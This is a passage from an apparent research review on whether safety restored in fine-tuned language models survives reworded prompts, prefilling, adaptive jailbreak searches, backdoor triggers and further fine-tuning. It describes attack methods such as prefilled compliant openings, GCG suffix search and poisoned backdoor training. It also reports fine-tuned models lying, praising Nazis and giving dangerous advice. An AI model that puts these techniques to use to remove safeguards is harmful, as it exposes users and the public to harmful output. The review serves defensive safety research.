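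Language-model judges disagree too. *MUSE* (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 the same 190 answers and instructions. GPT-4o labelled 12.1% of the answers as full compliance and GPT-5.2 labelled 4.7%, a difference of 14 answers. Beyer and colleagues ran two popular judges, the HarmBench classifier and the StrongREJECT judge, on 5.3 million answers. Across four models derived from the same Mistral 7B, the gap between the judges' ASRs varied by up to 24 points. Fine-tuning can therefore change how a judge scores a model as well as how the model behaves.

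*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides the most pessimistic evidence. It collected 6,642 human labels for answers to harmful requests, mostly obtained through jailbreaks. On a set balanced between harmful and harmless answers, four common judges did little better than chance. Even when the judges agreed, they were not reliably right. However, the study included only answers that another judge had flagged as harmful, so it left out plain refusals, which are easy to judge, and could not measure how often judges miss harmful answers.

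A judge can do much better on other material. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), Llama Guard 3 agreed with the consensus of two human raters on 94.8% of 97 answers. All five of its errors labelled a safe answer as harmful, which makes a repair look worse than it is. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested the same judge, so high accuracy in one setting does not carry over to another. For a repair with a reported ASR near zero, the more worrying error is a harmful answer labelled safe, which can be found only by reading some of the answers that the judge passed.

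### How much the score changes from run to run

Fraser and colleagues measured how much chance affects safety after fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two sets of everyday instructions, repeating each run with five random seeds, which fix random choices in training such as the order of the examples. Every fine-tuned model was less safe than its original, but the size of the drop varied. In the most extreme case, Llama models trained with the same data and settings answered from 73% to 82% of the SORRY-Bench requests. Some of that variation came from randomness in how the models generated their answers.

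Results also varied between repeated tests of the same model, generally more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. Raising the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, increased the average score for the Llama models but made no clear difference for Mistral.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four models, without fine-tuning them, on 876 harmful requests at four temperatures and with five seeds. Depending on the model, the answers to 18% to 28% of the requests did not all get the same label (refusal, partial help or full help). Even at temperature 0, where a model always chooses its most probable next token, the label changed between runs for 5% to 12% of the requests. Some of those changes came from the judge. For Llama 3.1, the label of a single answer matched the request's most common label across all settings 92.5% of the time.

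Many of these changes cancel out when averaged over hundreds of requests, so an ASR varies less than the results for individual requests. But they matter for a claim such as "the model answered none of the 330", because a request that a model usually refuses may still get a harmful answer on the tenth attempt. Larsen recommends one answer per request at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

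The results of safety training also vary with the random seed. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with three recipes, using two seeds for each. The largest difference between runs of the same recipe was 2.3 points in the rate of unsafe answers and 8.0 points in over-refusal on one benchmark.

### A repair with 30 prompts

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) measures a safety repair more carefully than most repair studies and is unusually open about its own weaknesses. The repaired model, VibeThinker-3B, is a small model that its developers built by training Qwen2.5-3B to reason step by step. It shows the user its written reasoning before its final answer.

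Their method, ESPG, used 30 training prompts, half harmful and half harmless. At each step it made 30 copies of the model, added random noise to the weights of each copy, and let each copy answer ten of the prompts. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, graded the answers. The method then moved the weights towards the copies with the best grades:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\alpha\,\hat g_t-\alpha\lambda(\theta_t-\theta_{\text{start}})$$

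*θ*ₜ stands for the weights at step *t*, *ĝ*ₜ is the average of the noise, weighted by the grades, and *α* sets the size of the step. The last term, an anchor of strength *λ*, pulls the weights back towards their starting values. Refusing a harmful request received a high grade, with three quarters of the grade based on the final answer and one quarter on the reasoning. Helping with a harmless request also received a high grade, and a missing answer scored zero.

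During training, the model also received an instruction to refuse harmful requests. Without it, the model might never refuse the hardest prompts and so have no good behaviour to learn from. Latif and colleagues removed the instruction for the test because people who download an open model may not include one.

The test used 200 harmful requests, half from SORRY-Bench and half from AILuminate, with eight responses to each. The table gives the share of responses the judge rated unsafe when it saw only the final answer and when it also saw the reasoning.

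| Model | Final answer unsafe | Whole response unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B (original) | 12.3% | 10.5% |
| VibeThinker-3B (fine-tuned) | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Repaired with ESPG | 10.4% | 9.9% |
| Same method without the anchor | 14.9% | 13.8% |
| GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method | 16.4% | 15.2% |

The repair reduced the unsafe rate for whole responses by 5.5 points (95% interval 3.5 to 7.6). It helped on both benchmarks, and the model solved only one fewer of 200 maths problems. The repaired model's unsafe rate is close to the original Qwen's, although Latif and colleagues did not test that difference statistically. The damage before the repair was mild, about five points, and the repaired model still gave harmful help in about one in ten responses.

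The repair used few prompts but took a lot of computing, because it required generating 90,000 training answers, about 3,000 for each prompt, and grading them with the judge.

### Where the result could mislead

A reasoning model can give harmful help in its reasoning and then refuse in its final answer. A judge that sees only the answer would call that response safe. Latif and colleagues measured this in a separate audit of Qwen3 models, whose reasoning users can switch on or off. For the model with 1.7 billion parameters, switching reasoning on raised the share of unsafe final answers by 9.2 percentage points, but the share of responses with harmful help in either the reasoning or the answer rose by 13.4 points.

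Showing the judge the whole response does not fully solve the problem. In the repair test, for 41 of the unrepaired model's 1,600 responses, the judge labelled the final answer unsafe on its own but the whole response safe. This helps explain why the rates in the table are lower for whole responses than for final answers. The judge also saw only the first 4,000 and last 2,000 characters of long responses, so it could miss harmful content in the middle.

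Missing answers can make a model look safer than it is. In the same audit, VibeThinker-3B received 1,200 AILuminate requests but gave a final answer to only 765. The judge labelled 140 of those answers (18.3%) unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would lower the rate to 11.7%, although the model had not refused those requests. At temperature 0, it had often got stuck repeating itself and never finished reasoning. In the repair test, which used ordinary sampling, the model answered 97% of the time before the repair and 98% after it, so missing answers do not explain the repair's success.

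A more serious weakness is that Claude Opus 4.8 both graded the training answers and judged the test answers, using very similar instructions. The repaired model may therefore have learned to avoid what Opus labels unsafe rather than what is harmful. Latif and colleagues had Opus re-judge one set of answers five times, and it gave 98.7% of them the same label every time. This shows that Opus is consistent, but it could still be making the same mistakes each time.

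Other judges gave quite different rates. On a shared set of responses, Claude Haiku labelled about 23% unsafe, a GPT model 16% and a version of Opus 11%. Latif and colleagues report that the judges still ranked models in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.98. But in the three examples they print, each judge rated a different model least safe. None of these comparisons rescored the main test of the repaired model against the unrepaired one.

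They also trained each method with only one seed, so the interval of 3.5 to 7.6 points covers the choice of requests and the randomness in the answers, but not variation between runs of the repair. Fraser and colleagues' nine-point range came from different models and ordinary fine-tuning, but it is larger than the whole effect of this repair. Latif and colleagues had also checked earlier versions of their method on the same 200 requests, so the final version may suit those requests better than new ones.

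Testing a single answer per request can give misleading results. Latif and colleagues did this in two preliminary evaluations of the same saved models, both at temperature 0 with the same recorded settings. GRPO appeared to make the model less safe by 3.0 points in the first evaluation and safer by 5.5 points in the second. The main test, with eight answers per request, found almost no effect. The benefit of ESPG was also much less clear in the preliminary evaluations. Unsafe responses fell from 14 out of 200 before the repair to 11 after it in the first evaluation, and from 20 to 18 in the second, which used a majority vote over repeated judgments.

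Repeating the answers helps, but only up to a point. If *p*ᵢ is the chance that a model gives an unsafe response to request *i*, and *h̄*ᵢ is the share of its *K* responses to that request that are unsafe, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar h_i)=\mathrm{Var}(p_i)+\frac{1}{K}\,\mathbb{E}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]$$

The first term is the variation in difficulty between requests, which repeated answers don't reduce. The second is the randomness in the answers, which eight answers per request cut to an eighth. Using more requests reduces both terms of the error in the overall rate. Comparing two models on the same requests also removes much of the first term, because models tend to fail on the same ones.

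### What happened with reworded requests

Latif and colleagues also tested whether refusals held up when harmful requests were rewritten. SORRY-Bench rewrites each request in 20 ways. Six change the writing style, five add persuasion, four use ciphers and five are translations. Its judge, a fine-tuned Mistral model, measures how often the tested model complies.

| Model | Original wording | Average of 20 styles | Most effective style |
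|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.2% | 38.0% | 94.3% |
| VibeThinker-3B | 38.5% | 29.0% | 58.8% |
| Repaired VibeThinker-3B | 19.0% | 14.3% | 23.4% |

Testing requests in only one wording can greatly underestimate how often a model complies. Qwen2.5-3B complied with 28.2% of the original requests but with 94.3% when they came with a misleading justification.

The repaired model did much better. Slang was the most effective style against it, and it complied with persuasion only 15.7% of the time on average, although persuasion worked best on most of the other models. The improvement was measured with a judge that was not used in training, so it is the best available evidence that the repair did more than fit the model to Claude Opus's judgments.

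The repaired model's results call for caution. Latif and colleagues added them in a later revision, and they warn that the scores for the original wording may come from different answering and judging settings. The reported increase for slang is 5.7 points, but the rates in the table differ by 4.4. The averages across styles make every model look safer than it is, because a model that cannot read a cipher scores the same as one that refuses. The repaired model complied with 3.9% of the cipher requests, which may reflect its ability to read them more than its safety. The test also uses only fixed rewordings, so deliberate attacks on the repaired model need a separate test.

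### What a sound basic measurement contains

A basic test should put the same requests to the original, fine-tuned and repaired models. A reasonable minimum is several hundred requests from at least two benchmarks, including one unrelated to the repair's training data. The final test should use requests that the developers did not consult while choosing the method or its settings. A claim about a particular kind of harm, such as malware or medical advice, needs enough requests in that category.

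The models should answer each request several times, at the temperature and in the reasoning mode that users will have. Fine-tuning and repair should each be run with several seeds, and the results should show the spread between runs. Missing answers should be counted separately, and so should harmful content in the reasoning of reasoning models.

At least two judges that supplied no grades for the repair should score the answers. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 answers by hand for each new method. For a repair, the sample should include answers that the judges labelled safe. It should also cover both the fine-tuned and the repaired model, because a judge may be accurate on only one of them. The report should give an interval for the *difference* between the original and repaired models, because a claim of full restoration is about that difference.

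This is a manageable amount of work. If each of 11 models (one original, five fine-tuned and their five repaired versions) answers each of SORRY-Bench's 440 requests eight times, the total is 38,720 answers. Latif and colleagues generated more than twice that many to train a single repair.

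## Does restored safety survive prompts that the repair was not tested on?

Restored safety holds up only partly when the prompts change. In one detailed test on Llama 3.1, a repair undid more than 90% of the damage from fine-tuning when the model received plain harmful requests, but only half of it when the testers also supplied the first few words of the answer. Prompts that resemble the harmful training data can also bring back bad behaviour that ordinary prompts no longer trigger, although the main study that looked for this behaviour after a repair found very little of it.

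Latif and colleagues reworded only the user's request. The tests described here also change how the answer begins, or add to the prompt some feature of the data that damaged the model's safety.

### How refusal can depend on the first few words

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the request and on everything already written. A harmful answer therefore needs an opening that complies and a continuation that delivers the harmful content. In simplified form,

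$$P(\text{harmful answer}\mid x)\approx P(o\mid x)\times P(\text{harmful continuation}\mid x,o)$$

where *x* is the request and *o* is a compliant opening. A refusal benchmark measures the product of the two probabilities. Prefilling supplies the opening, so it measures the second probability alone. Suppose a repair cuts the chance of a compliant opening to 1% but leaves a 60% chance that the model will carry on once it has started. The benchmark then gives an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.6%, and prefilling gives 60%.

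Training on refusals acts mainly on the opening. The loss for a refusal *y* with *T* tokens is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where *y*<sub>&lt;t</sub> stands for the words before position *t*. Those earlier words always come from the refusal itself. The training examples never show the model an answer that has begun to comply and then stops, so it has no direct lesson in how to recover from a bad start. A repair that uses one or ten ordinary refusals has the same gap.

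In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) add an explanation based on the strength of the training signal. The first tokens of an answer influence every later prediction, so the weights that control them receive corrections from many terms of the loss. Later tokens have little effect on terms other than their own. Safety training would therefore change the start of an answer a lot and the rest only slightly, which researchers call shallow alignment.

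They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence on harmful requests between a safety-trained Llama model and its base model, which had no safety training. It was about 1.8 at the first positions of the answer and about 0.5 further on. The decline fits their account of weakening gradients, but also the simpler explanation that refusal examples contain no compliant openings.

### What prefilling did to a repaired model

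The best evidence on repaired models comes from the curvature-aware method of Bach and colleagues, which they first released in November 2025 and published in a journal in April 2026. As described earlier, the method makes harmful text less probable while limiting the rise in the task loss. Each update to the weights follows

$$\Delta\theta=H_{\text{retain}}^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta_{\text{tuned}})$$

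where ∇*L*<sub>forget</sub> is the direction that raises the loss on harmful text fastest and *H*<sub>retain</sub> describes how sharply the task loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by the inverse shrinks the step wherever a small change would hurt the task. Bach and colleagues approximate the inverse, because the full matrix would be far too large to compute. They apply three rounds of updates, using 50 harmful examples for the gradient and another 256 to help estimate the curvature.

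For the prefilling test, they returned to the AdvBench requests that they had used to measure plain refusals, and started each answer with four tokens that were not a refusal. The table compares the two tests on Llama-3.1-8B. "Damage undone" is the fall in ASR from the fine-tuned model as a share of the rise that fine-tuning had caused:

$$\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{fine-tuned}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{treated}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{fine-tuned}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{original}}}$$

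| Model | ASR: plain requests | ASR: prefilled | Damage undone: plain | Damage undone: prefilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.4% | 47.4% | – | – |
| Fine-tuned | 25.5% | 78.4% | – | – |
| Curvature-aware repair | 3.0% | 63.0% | 93% | 50% |
| SaLoRA | 8.1% | 69.3% | 72% | 29% |
| Safe LoRA | 11.0% | 73.4% | 60% | 16% |
| Vaccine | 21.3% | 71.9% | 17% | 21% |

SaLoRA changes how the model is fine-tuned, and Vaccine hardens the model before fine-tuning, so the last columns show damage that these two methods prevented rather than repaired.

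On plain requests, the repaired model looks nearly as safe as the original. Under prefilling, it gives harmful answers to 63.0% of requests, midway between the fine-tuned model and the original. Bach and colleagues describe this as approaching the original's robustness, which is generous because the repaired model is still almost 16 points worse. With nearly 400 requests, sampling error is about 5 points either way, so both the improvement and the remaining gap are probably real.

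Dividing the plain rate by the prefilled rate gives an estimate of how often each model opens with compliance, which is about 3% for the original model, 33% for the fine-tuned model and 5% for the repaired model. Fine-tuning raised the chance of continuing after a compliant opening from 47% to 78%, and the repair lowered it only to 63%. The estimate is rough because a model's own compliant openings may differ from the four tokens that the testers supplied, but it suggests that the repair mostly corrected how answers begin.

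That is a little surprising for a method that lowers the probability of whole harmful texts instead of teaching a refusal. It happens possibly because the loss adds up over all the tokens in a text, so the repair can raise the total by making a few early tokens very improbable without making later ones much less likely. The comparison with other methods also shows that a high loss on harmful text does not guarantee safe behaviour. An unlearning method called GradDiff raised that loss to 44.0, the highest in the comparison, but the model still gave harmful answers to 22.0% of plain requests.

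SaLoRA and Safe LoRA show the same pattern as the curvature-aware repair. Both removed most of the damage on plain requests but less than a third of it under prefilling. Safe LoRA did much better than Vaccine on plain requests but slightly worse under prefilling, so a refusal benchmark is not reliable even for ranking methods by their resistance to this attack.

All these prefilling results come from one model after LoRA training on harmless instructions. More damaging fine-tuning could leave a larger gap. When Bach and colleagues updated every weight during fine-tuning, their repair left the models well short of full recovery even on plain requests. It reduced Llama 3.1's ASR from 42.0% to 10.5%, and Llama 2's from 52.0% to 22.5%.

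### Can a repair reach the later words?

The incomplete-learning study tries to extend safety beyond the opening. Bach and colleagues look for what they call base-favoured tokens, which are tokens that the base model considers more probable than the safety-trained model does:

$$\mathcal{B}_t=\{v:\pi_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})>\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})\}$$

They treat these tokens as signs of unfinished safety training, though most are punctuation, formatting and common words rather than anything harmful. Their presence proves little by itself, because each model's probabilities add up to 1, so if the two models differ at all, the base model must favour some tokens. Suppressing them gives more useful evidence. When the researchers lowered these tokens' scores while the original Llama-3.1-8B was writing, the ASR under four-token prefilling fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and scores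 on most general benchmarks moved by only a point or two.

Doing this for every token requires running two models at once, so they also built the correction into the weights. The model learns to imitate a "teacher" whose scores for the next token are

$$z_{\text{teacher}}=z_{\text{aligned}}+0.2\,(z_{\text{aligned}}-z_{\text{base}})$$

This exaggerates the changes that safety training made. A penalty also lowers the scores of the base model's 100 most likely tokens. The training data includes 330 harmful requests with harmful answers, so training covers the situation that prefilling creates, in which a harmful answer is already partly written. The method needs access to the base model and more data than a one-example repair.

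On the same kind of fine-tuned Llama 3.1, the method brought ASR to 1.0% on plain requests and 44.5% under prefilling, compared with 1.4% and 47.4% for the original model. The differences are too small to show that the repaired model is safer than the original, but the similar rates support the claim that the repair restored resistance to prefilling as well as refusal of plain requests. The curvature-aware repair left ASR at 63.0% on what appears to be the same prefilling test.

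Even so, a model restored fully to the original's level of safety still continues almost half of the harmful answers started for it. The original Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers 47.4% of the time when the supplied opening was four tokens long, but 90.1% of the time with the longer opening that Bach and colleagues used in their main experiments. The repaired model's 44.5% appears to come from the four-token test, so it does not show how that model would respond to the longer opening.

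They did use the longer openings on models they had strengthened before any fine-tuning, but these runs test the same training method as a hardening defence rather than as a repair.

| Model | Prefilling ASR: original | Prefilling ASR: strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 96.1% | 16.4% |

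After a forced bad opening, the strengthened Qwen 3 considered the safety of the request and then gave a safe answer in 196 of 384 tests, compared with nine for the original model. Such results make it plausible that training can affect the later words of a response, but the benefit varies a lot between models. The two studies share several researchers, including Bach, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

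### Why fixed attacks overstate robustness

Supplying four tokens is a very simple attack, and the researchers did not adapt it to the repair they were testing. Someone who wanted a harmful answer would try something else if the first attempt failed.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) criticises the common practice of testing defences with a fixed set of published attack prompts that worked against some earlier models. The paper instead used attackers that adapt to the defence they face, including people and search algorithms driven by language models. These attackers fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that a model reads.

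The reason is partly arithmetic. Let *H* be the list of harmful requests, *a*₀ a fixed attack and *A* the set of attacks that an attacker could try. Then

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{fixed}}=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H}\mathbf{1}[a_0\text{ works on }x]$$

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{adaptive}}=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H}\max_{a\in A}\mathbf{1}[a\text{ works on }x]$$

If *A* includes the fixed attack, the second number can't be lower than the first. A fixed test therefore gives only a lower limit on what a determined attacker could achieve. The gap can be large. If each attempt on a request has a 3% chance of success and the attempts are independent, at least one of 100 attempts will succeed 95% of the time. Real attempts are rarely independent, so blind repetition would usually succeed less often than this, but a good search that uses the results of failed attempts can succeed more often.

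Fixed lists also become less useful as they age, because developers of later models can train against published prompts. A model that has learned to recognise those prompts may still fail on a new variation. In that case, a low ASR shows mainly that the old attacks no longer work.

Many repairs make no attempt to resist jailbreaks, so there is little reason to expect them to do better than the 12 broken defences, which were designed to do so. The results for those defences do not, however, give a success rate for repaired models. A repair's method also suggests where an informed attacker would look. A repair that teaches only how to begin a refusal is open to prefilling. *SLDR*'s weak point is the step that sorts the prompts, because a harmful request classified as harmless goes to the unrepaired model.

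Automated searches come closer to an adaptive test, although a standard search may still be poorly suited to a particular defence. In the incomplete-learning study, Bach and colleagues used GCG, a program that searches for text to add to a harmful request. They report a success rate of 51.0% ± 42.9 points against the original Llama 2 and 0.4% ± 0.9 points against their strengthened version. The spread for the original is so wide that a single search could have made it look either very safe or very unsafe. GCG usually searches for text that makes a compliant opening likely. A model that returns to refusing after such an opening could withstand GCG and still fail against a search aimed at the whole answer.

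As with plain requests, testers need to compare the repaired model with the original. They should run a fresh search for prompts on each model, with the same rules and the same number of attempts. Reusing prompts found on the original would mean testing the repaired model on a fixed list again.

### Questions that look like the harmful training data

Fine-tuning can teach a model to behave badly only when a prompt has a certain feature, so an ordinary user, not just an attacker, can trigger the bad behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens after a developer tries to repair a model.

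They first trained GPT-4o on coding tasks in which the assistant always wrote insecure code, without being asked to or warning the user. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a narrow kind of bad training data leads to bad behaviour on unrelated subjects. Models trained this way may give dangerous medical advice, praise Nazis or lie about facts, although their training data contained none of that.

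Dubiński and colleagues tried to repair the model with a second round of fine-tuning on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 benign examples. They took ordinary user requests from a public Anthropic dataset and had GPT-4.1 write the answers. They repeated the training with three random seeds for each amount of data.

They then asked eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what the model would do as ruler of the world. They collected 100 answers to each question from each model at temperature 1. One version of the prompt contained only the question. The other added an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. The instruction was harmless and only made the conversation look more like the coding tasks.

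More benign training reduced misalignment in both versions. After 10,000 examples, misaligned answers to the plain questions almost disappeared, and the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, was close to the original's. With the coding instruction, 0.41% of the answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers with the same instruction.

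Each version produced 2,400 answers (eight questions, 100 answers per question and three training runs), so a rate of 0.41% means roughly ten misaligned answers with the coding instruction, compared with about one without it. The ratio of ten is therefore very imprecise. In the GPT-4o model that the paper examines question by question, the cue also produced misaligned answers to only two of the eight questions.

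The difference itself is more credible than its exact size, because it appeared in other experiments. Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-4.1 and in DeepSeek-V3.1, which they trained on up to 43,000 benign examples. They also found it when they took the benign requests from Alpaca and when they used other coding cues, including a note that the user was a professional Python programmer.

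The benign training seems to have removed most of the conditional misalignment too. In earlier research that the paper cites, GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time normally and 65% of the time in a coding context. A fall from 65% to 0.41% would be a reduction of more than 99%, though the comparison is rough because the coding cue may not have been identical. The repair still left slightly more misalignment than the standard questions showed.

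### Why mixing leaves more behind

The residue was far larger when Dubiński and colleagues combined the same two kinds of data in a single training run. The table shows their results for GPT-4o and the earlier result for insecure code alone.

| Training | Misaligned: plain questions | Misaligned: with a coding cue |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only (earlier research) | 20% | 65% |
| One mixture, 20% insecure code | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
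| One mixture, 90% insecure code | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 benign examples | near zero | 0.41% |

The last three rows look almost the same on the plain questions. With the cue, the mixtures produced misaligned answers more than 50 times as often as the two-stage training did. GPT-4.1 had even higher rates of misaligned answers, at 31.2% for the mixture with 20% insecure code and 43.3% for the one with 90%.

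Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning both shifts the model's general behaviour and teaches behaviour tied to particular contexts. Benign data corrects the general shift more fully than the context-specific behaviour. This may also explain the gap between mixing and repair. In a mixture, the model trains on insecure code in coding contexts and good answers elsewhere, so it can fit all the data by telling the two contexts apart. A later round of purely benign training has no examples that reinforce the bad behaviour, so the weights that support it can drift even though little in the benign data corrects it directly.

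The same effect occurred in an experiment without code, where 20% of the training data was recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest was safe recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

These results matter for safety restoration because a customer's dataset may also mix a few harmful examples with thousands of useful ones. However, they do not measure ASR, because the questions were harmless and the benign data taught helpful answers, whereas a refusal benchmark uses harmful requests and most repairs teach refusals. The results therefore do not show how often a model repaired with refusals would answer a harmful request that came with a cue from its training data.

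### Why a hidden trigger stopped working

The backdoor test in *Safety at One Shot* comes close to that missing experiment, and its result was much more favourable. Zhang and colleagues repaired the models with a single refusal that did not contain the hidden trigger, and the trigger stopped working on Llama 3.1. The other two models still gave some harmful answers, but the trigger made little difference. After the repair, Mistral's ASR was 18.2% with the trigger and 15.5% without it, a difference of nine requests out of 330. Qwen's was 10.6% with the trigger and 9.1% without it, a difference of five.

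Sample size explains part of the apparent conflict with *Conditional misalignment*. If the repaired Llama still failed on 0.41% of triggered requests, a test of 330 such requests would show no failures about a quarter of the time.

The repairs also differed in how closely they matched the tests. Zhang and colleagues trained the model to refuse a harmful request and then tested whether it refused harmful requests. The benign examples in the GPT-4o study taught helpful conversation in general, but the test measured whether the model's character was still distorted in a coding context. Refusal may also have been easier to restore because the models could already refuse and the trigger was a fixed addition to a familiar kind of request, whereas a coding format can take many forms.

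The way the backdoor was trained probably matters as well. Before the repair, Zhang and colleagues' models also answered some harmful requests that lacked the trigger. Llama answered 12.4% of them, Mistral 45.5% and Qwen 58.2%. Training on a plain refusal therefore had harmful behaviour to correct. If a model already refuses every request that lacks the trigger, training on one more such refusal gives a loss close to zero and barely changes the weights.

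Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this explanation in *Patcher*. They built stronger backdoors with 5,000 poisoned examples. In the attack they describe, each harmful request appears twice in the training data, once with the trigger and a harmful answer, and once with a refusal and no trigger. This teaches the model to keep refusing unless it sees the trigger. They then tried to repair Llama-3.1-8B after five kinds of backdoor attack, each combined with four ordinary tasks.

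OneShot, a patching baseline that Gao and colleagues tested, left an attack success rate of at least 83% in 19 of the 20 settings and 43% in the other. The name suggests a method like that of Zhang and colleagues, but the two may not be identical, so the result is a reason for caution about one-example repairs rather than a failed replication. Gao and colleagues also had an interest in showing that their own method worked better.

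That method, called Patcher, uses the trigger in the repair. It starts from one reported prompt and the unsafe answer that the model gave. For each token in the prompt, it calculates

$$S_i=\lVert\nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L}(x,r)\rVert_2$$

where *e*ᵢ is the model's numerical representation of token *i*, and the loss measures how improbable the model considers the unsafe answer *r* to the prompt *x*. A high score means that a small change to that token would strongly affect the probability of the answer. The method sorts the tokens into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group and treats the high-scoring group as the trigger. It then inserts those tokens into 150 other harmful requests and trains the model to refuse the requests with and without them. Two further terms in the training loss keep its other behaviour close to what it was.

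After this repair, ASR with the trigger was between 0% and 5% in all 20 settings. The contrast with OneShot supports the idea that a repair must include a well-separated trigger to work against it. However, Patcher also used far more training data than a single refusal, so the experiment does not show that including the trigger caused the difference. Patcher also requires someone to report a failure first, so it cannot repair a trigger that nobody has noticed.

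A cleaner experiment would start from one model and separately vary the number of poisoned examples and whether the training data also contains refusals without the trigger. It would then apply the same one-example repair to every version. If the explanation based on leaked behaviour is right, the repair should fail mainly on models that still refuse reliably when the trigger is absent.

### Choosing prompts for a repaired model

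A company that repairs its customers' models usually has the data used to fine-tune them, and can base its test prompts on that data. If the data contains a recurring instruction, an unusual format or a narrow topic, testers can give harmful requests the same feature and compare the results with those for plain requests. They would need about 730 independent requests with that feature to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure if the true failure rate is 0.41%. Measuring such a low rate with any precision would take several thousand requests.

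People who download a model someone else fine-tuned are worse off because they may not know what to imitate. Dubiński and colleagues doubt that an exhaustive search for cues is practical, and another of their experiments shows how hard cues can be to guess. They trained GPT-4.1 on data that included an instruction to adopt an unexpected character and gave the model an unwanted persona. The persona mostly disappeared without that instruction, but it sometimes came back when they told the model *never* to adopt one.

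## Does restored safety survive further fine-tuning?

Restored safety probably does not survive fine-tuning meant to remove it, although almost nobody has tested this on a repaired model. Even defences designed to resist harmful fine-tuning usually fail if the attacker trains for long enough, and ordinary repairs are not designed to resist it. This matters more when other people can download the weights, because the developer cannot repair their copies. A company that runs the fine-tuning itself can repair the model again after each update.

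### Who trains the model next

Many customers keep fine-tuning their models on new, harmless data, and *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) notes that every round may weaken safety. The provider can repair the model after each round. Based on the GPU time that Zhang and colleagues report for the one-example repair in *Safety at One Shot*, twelve monthly repairs would take about a quarter of an hour in total. Safety does not need to survive the next update as long as the provider never deploys an unrepaired version. It is less clear whether the repair still works the tenth time, or whether repeated repairs weaken the new skill.

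Skipping a repair after further fine-tuning could leave a model answering many harmful requests. Guo and colleagues trained two versions of Llama 3.1, called Align-256 and Align-10k, on 100 harmless examples. Afterwards Align-256 answered 85.7% of harmful requests and Align-10k answered 59.6%. Judging by their names, the versions had probably received 256 and 10,000 safety examples beforehand. If so, safety wears off faster when it comes from less training, and a repair made from a handful of refusals might wear off faster still. However, a repaired model may have an advantage over Align-256, because some of its original safety training may remain.

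Some customers deliberately mix harmful examples into their fine-tuning data. In the tests of *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), this raised the attack success rate more than harmless data alone did. The provider can still repair the model after each upload, so the repair always comes after the attack. *Panacea* (2025) argues for repairing after fine-tuning for this reason, and found that defences applied beforehand fail once the attacker trains for enough steps. But repeating a repair helps only if it works against the new data. After a Llama model was fine-tuned on one set of 1,000 harmful examples, the one-example repair method left it giving only 13% safe answers. An attacker can also see what the repaired model refuses and adjust the next upload. The provider therefore has to test each version and withhold any that fails.

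Repeated repair offers no protection once the weights are public. Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) point out in *TamperBench* that repairs after fine-tuning depend on a provider having central control. Anyone who downloads a model can train it further in private, so any resistance to losing its safety must already be in the weights.

### How to measure the cost of a second break

A useful test compares how much training it takes to break the original model with how much it takes to break the repaired one. The cost of breaking a model *M* can be defined as

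$$N(M)=\min\{\,n:\ \mathrm{ASR}(M_n)\ge\tau\ \text{ and }\ C(M_n)\ge 0.9\,C(M)\,\}$$

where *M*ₙ is the model after *n* harmful examples or training steps, *τ* is a chosen level of harm such as an ASR of 50%, and *C* is a score for general capability. The ratio *N*(repaired)/*N*(original) then shows how durable the repair is. A ratio of 1 means that the repaired model is as hard to break as the original. If the original breaks after 100 examples and the repaired model after ten, the ratio is 0.1, even if both had an ASR of zero beforehand.

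There is a plausible reason to expect a ratio below 1. Most repairs add a change to the weights without taking the earlier one out:

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}}=\theta_{\text{original}}+\Delta_{\text{fine-tuning}}+\Delta_{\text{repair}}$$

If the repair is a very small change, an attacker may be able to bring back the harmful behaviour just by cancelling it. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang and colleagues raise the same concern about models trained with added matrices, because the matrices that made the model unsafe stay in it after realignment. Repairs that copy back original weights remove part of the earlier fine-tuning, so they might last longer.

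The re-attack should be run once with the original harmful data, to measure how quickly the model relearns what it was taught before, and once with new harmful data, to measure how easily it learns harmful behaviour in general. Both runs should be repeated on the original model.

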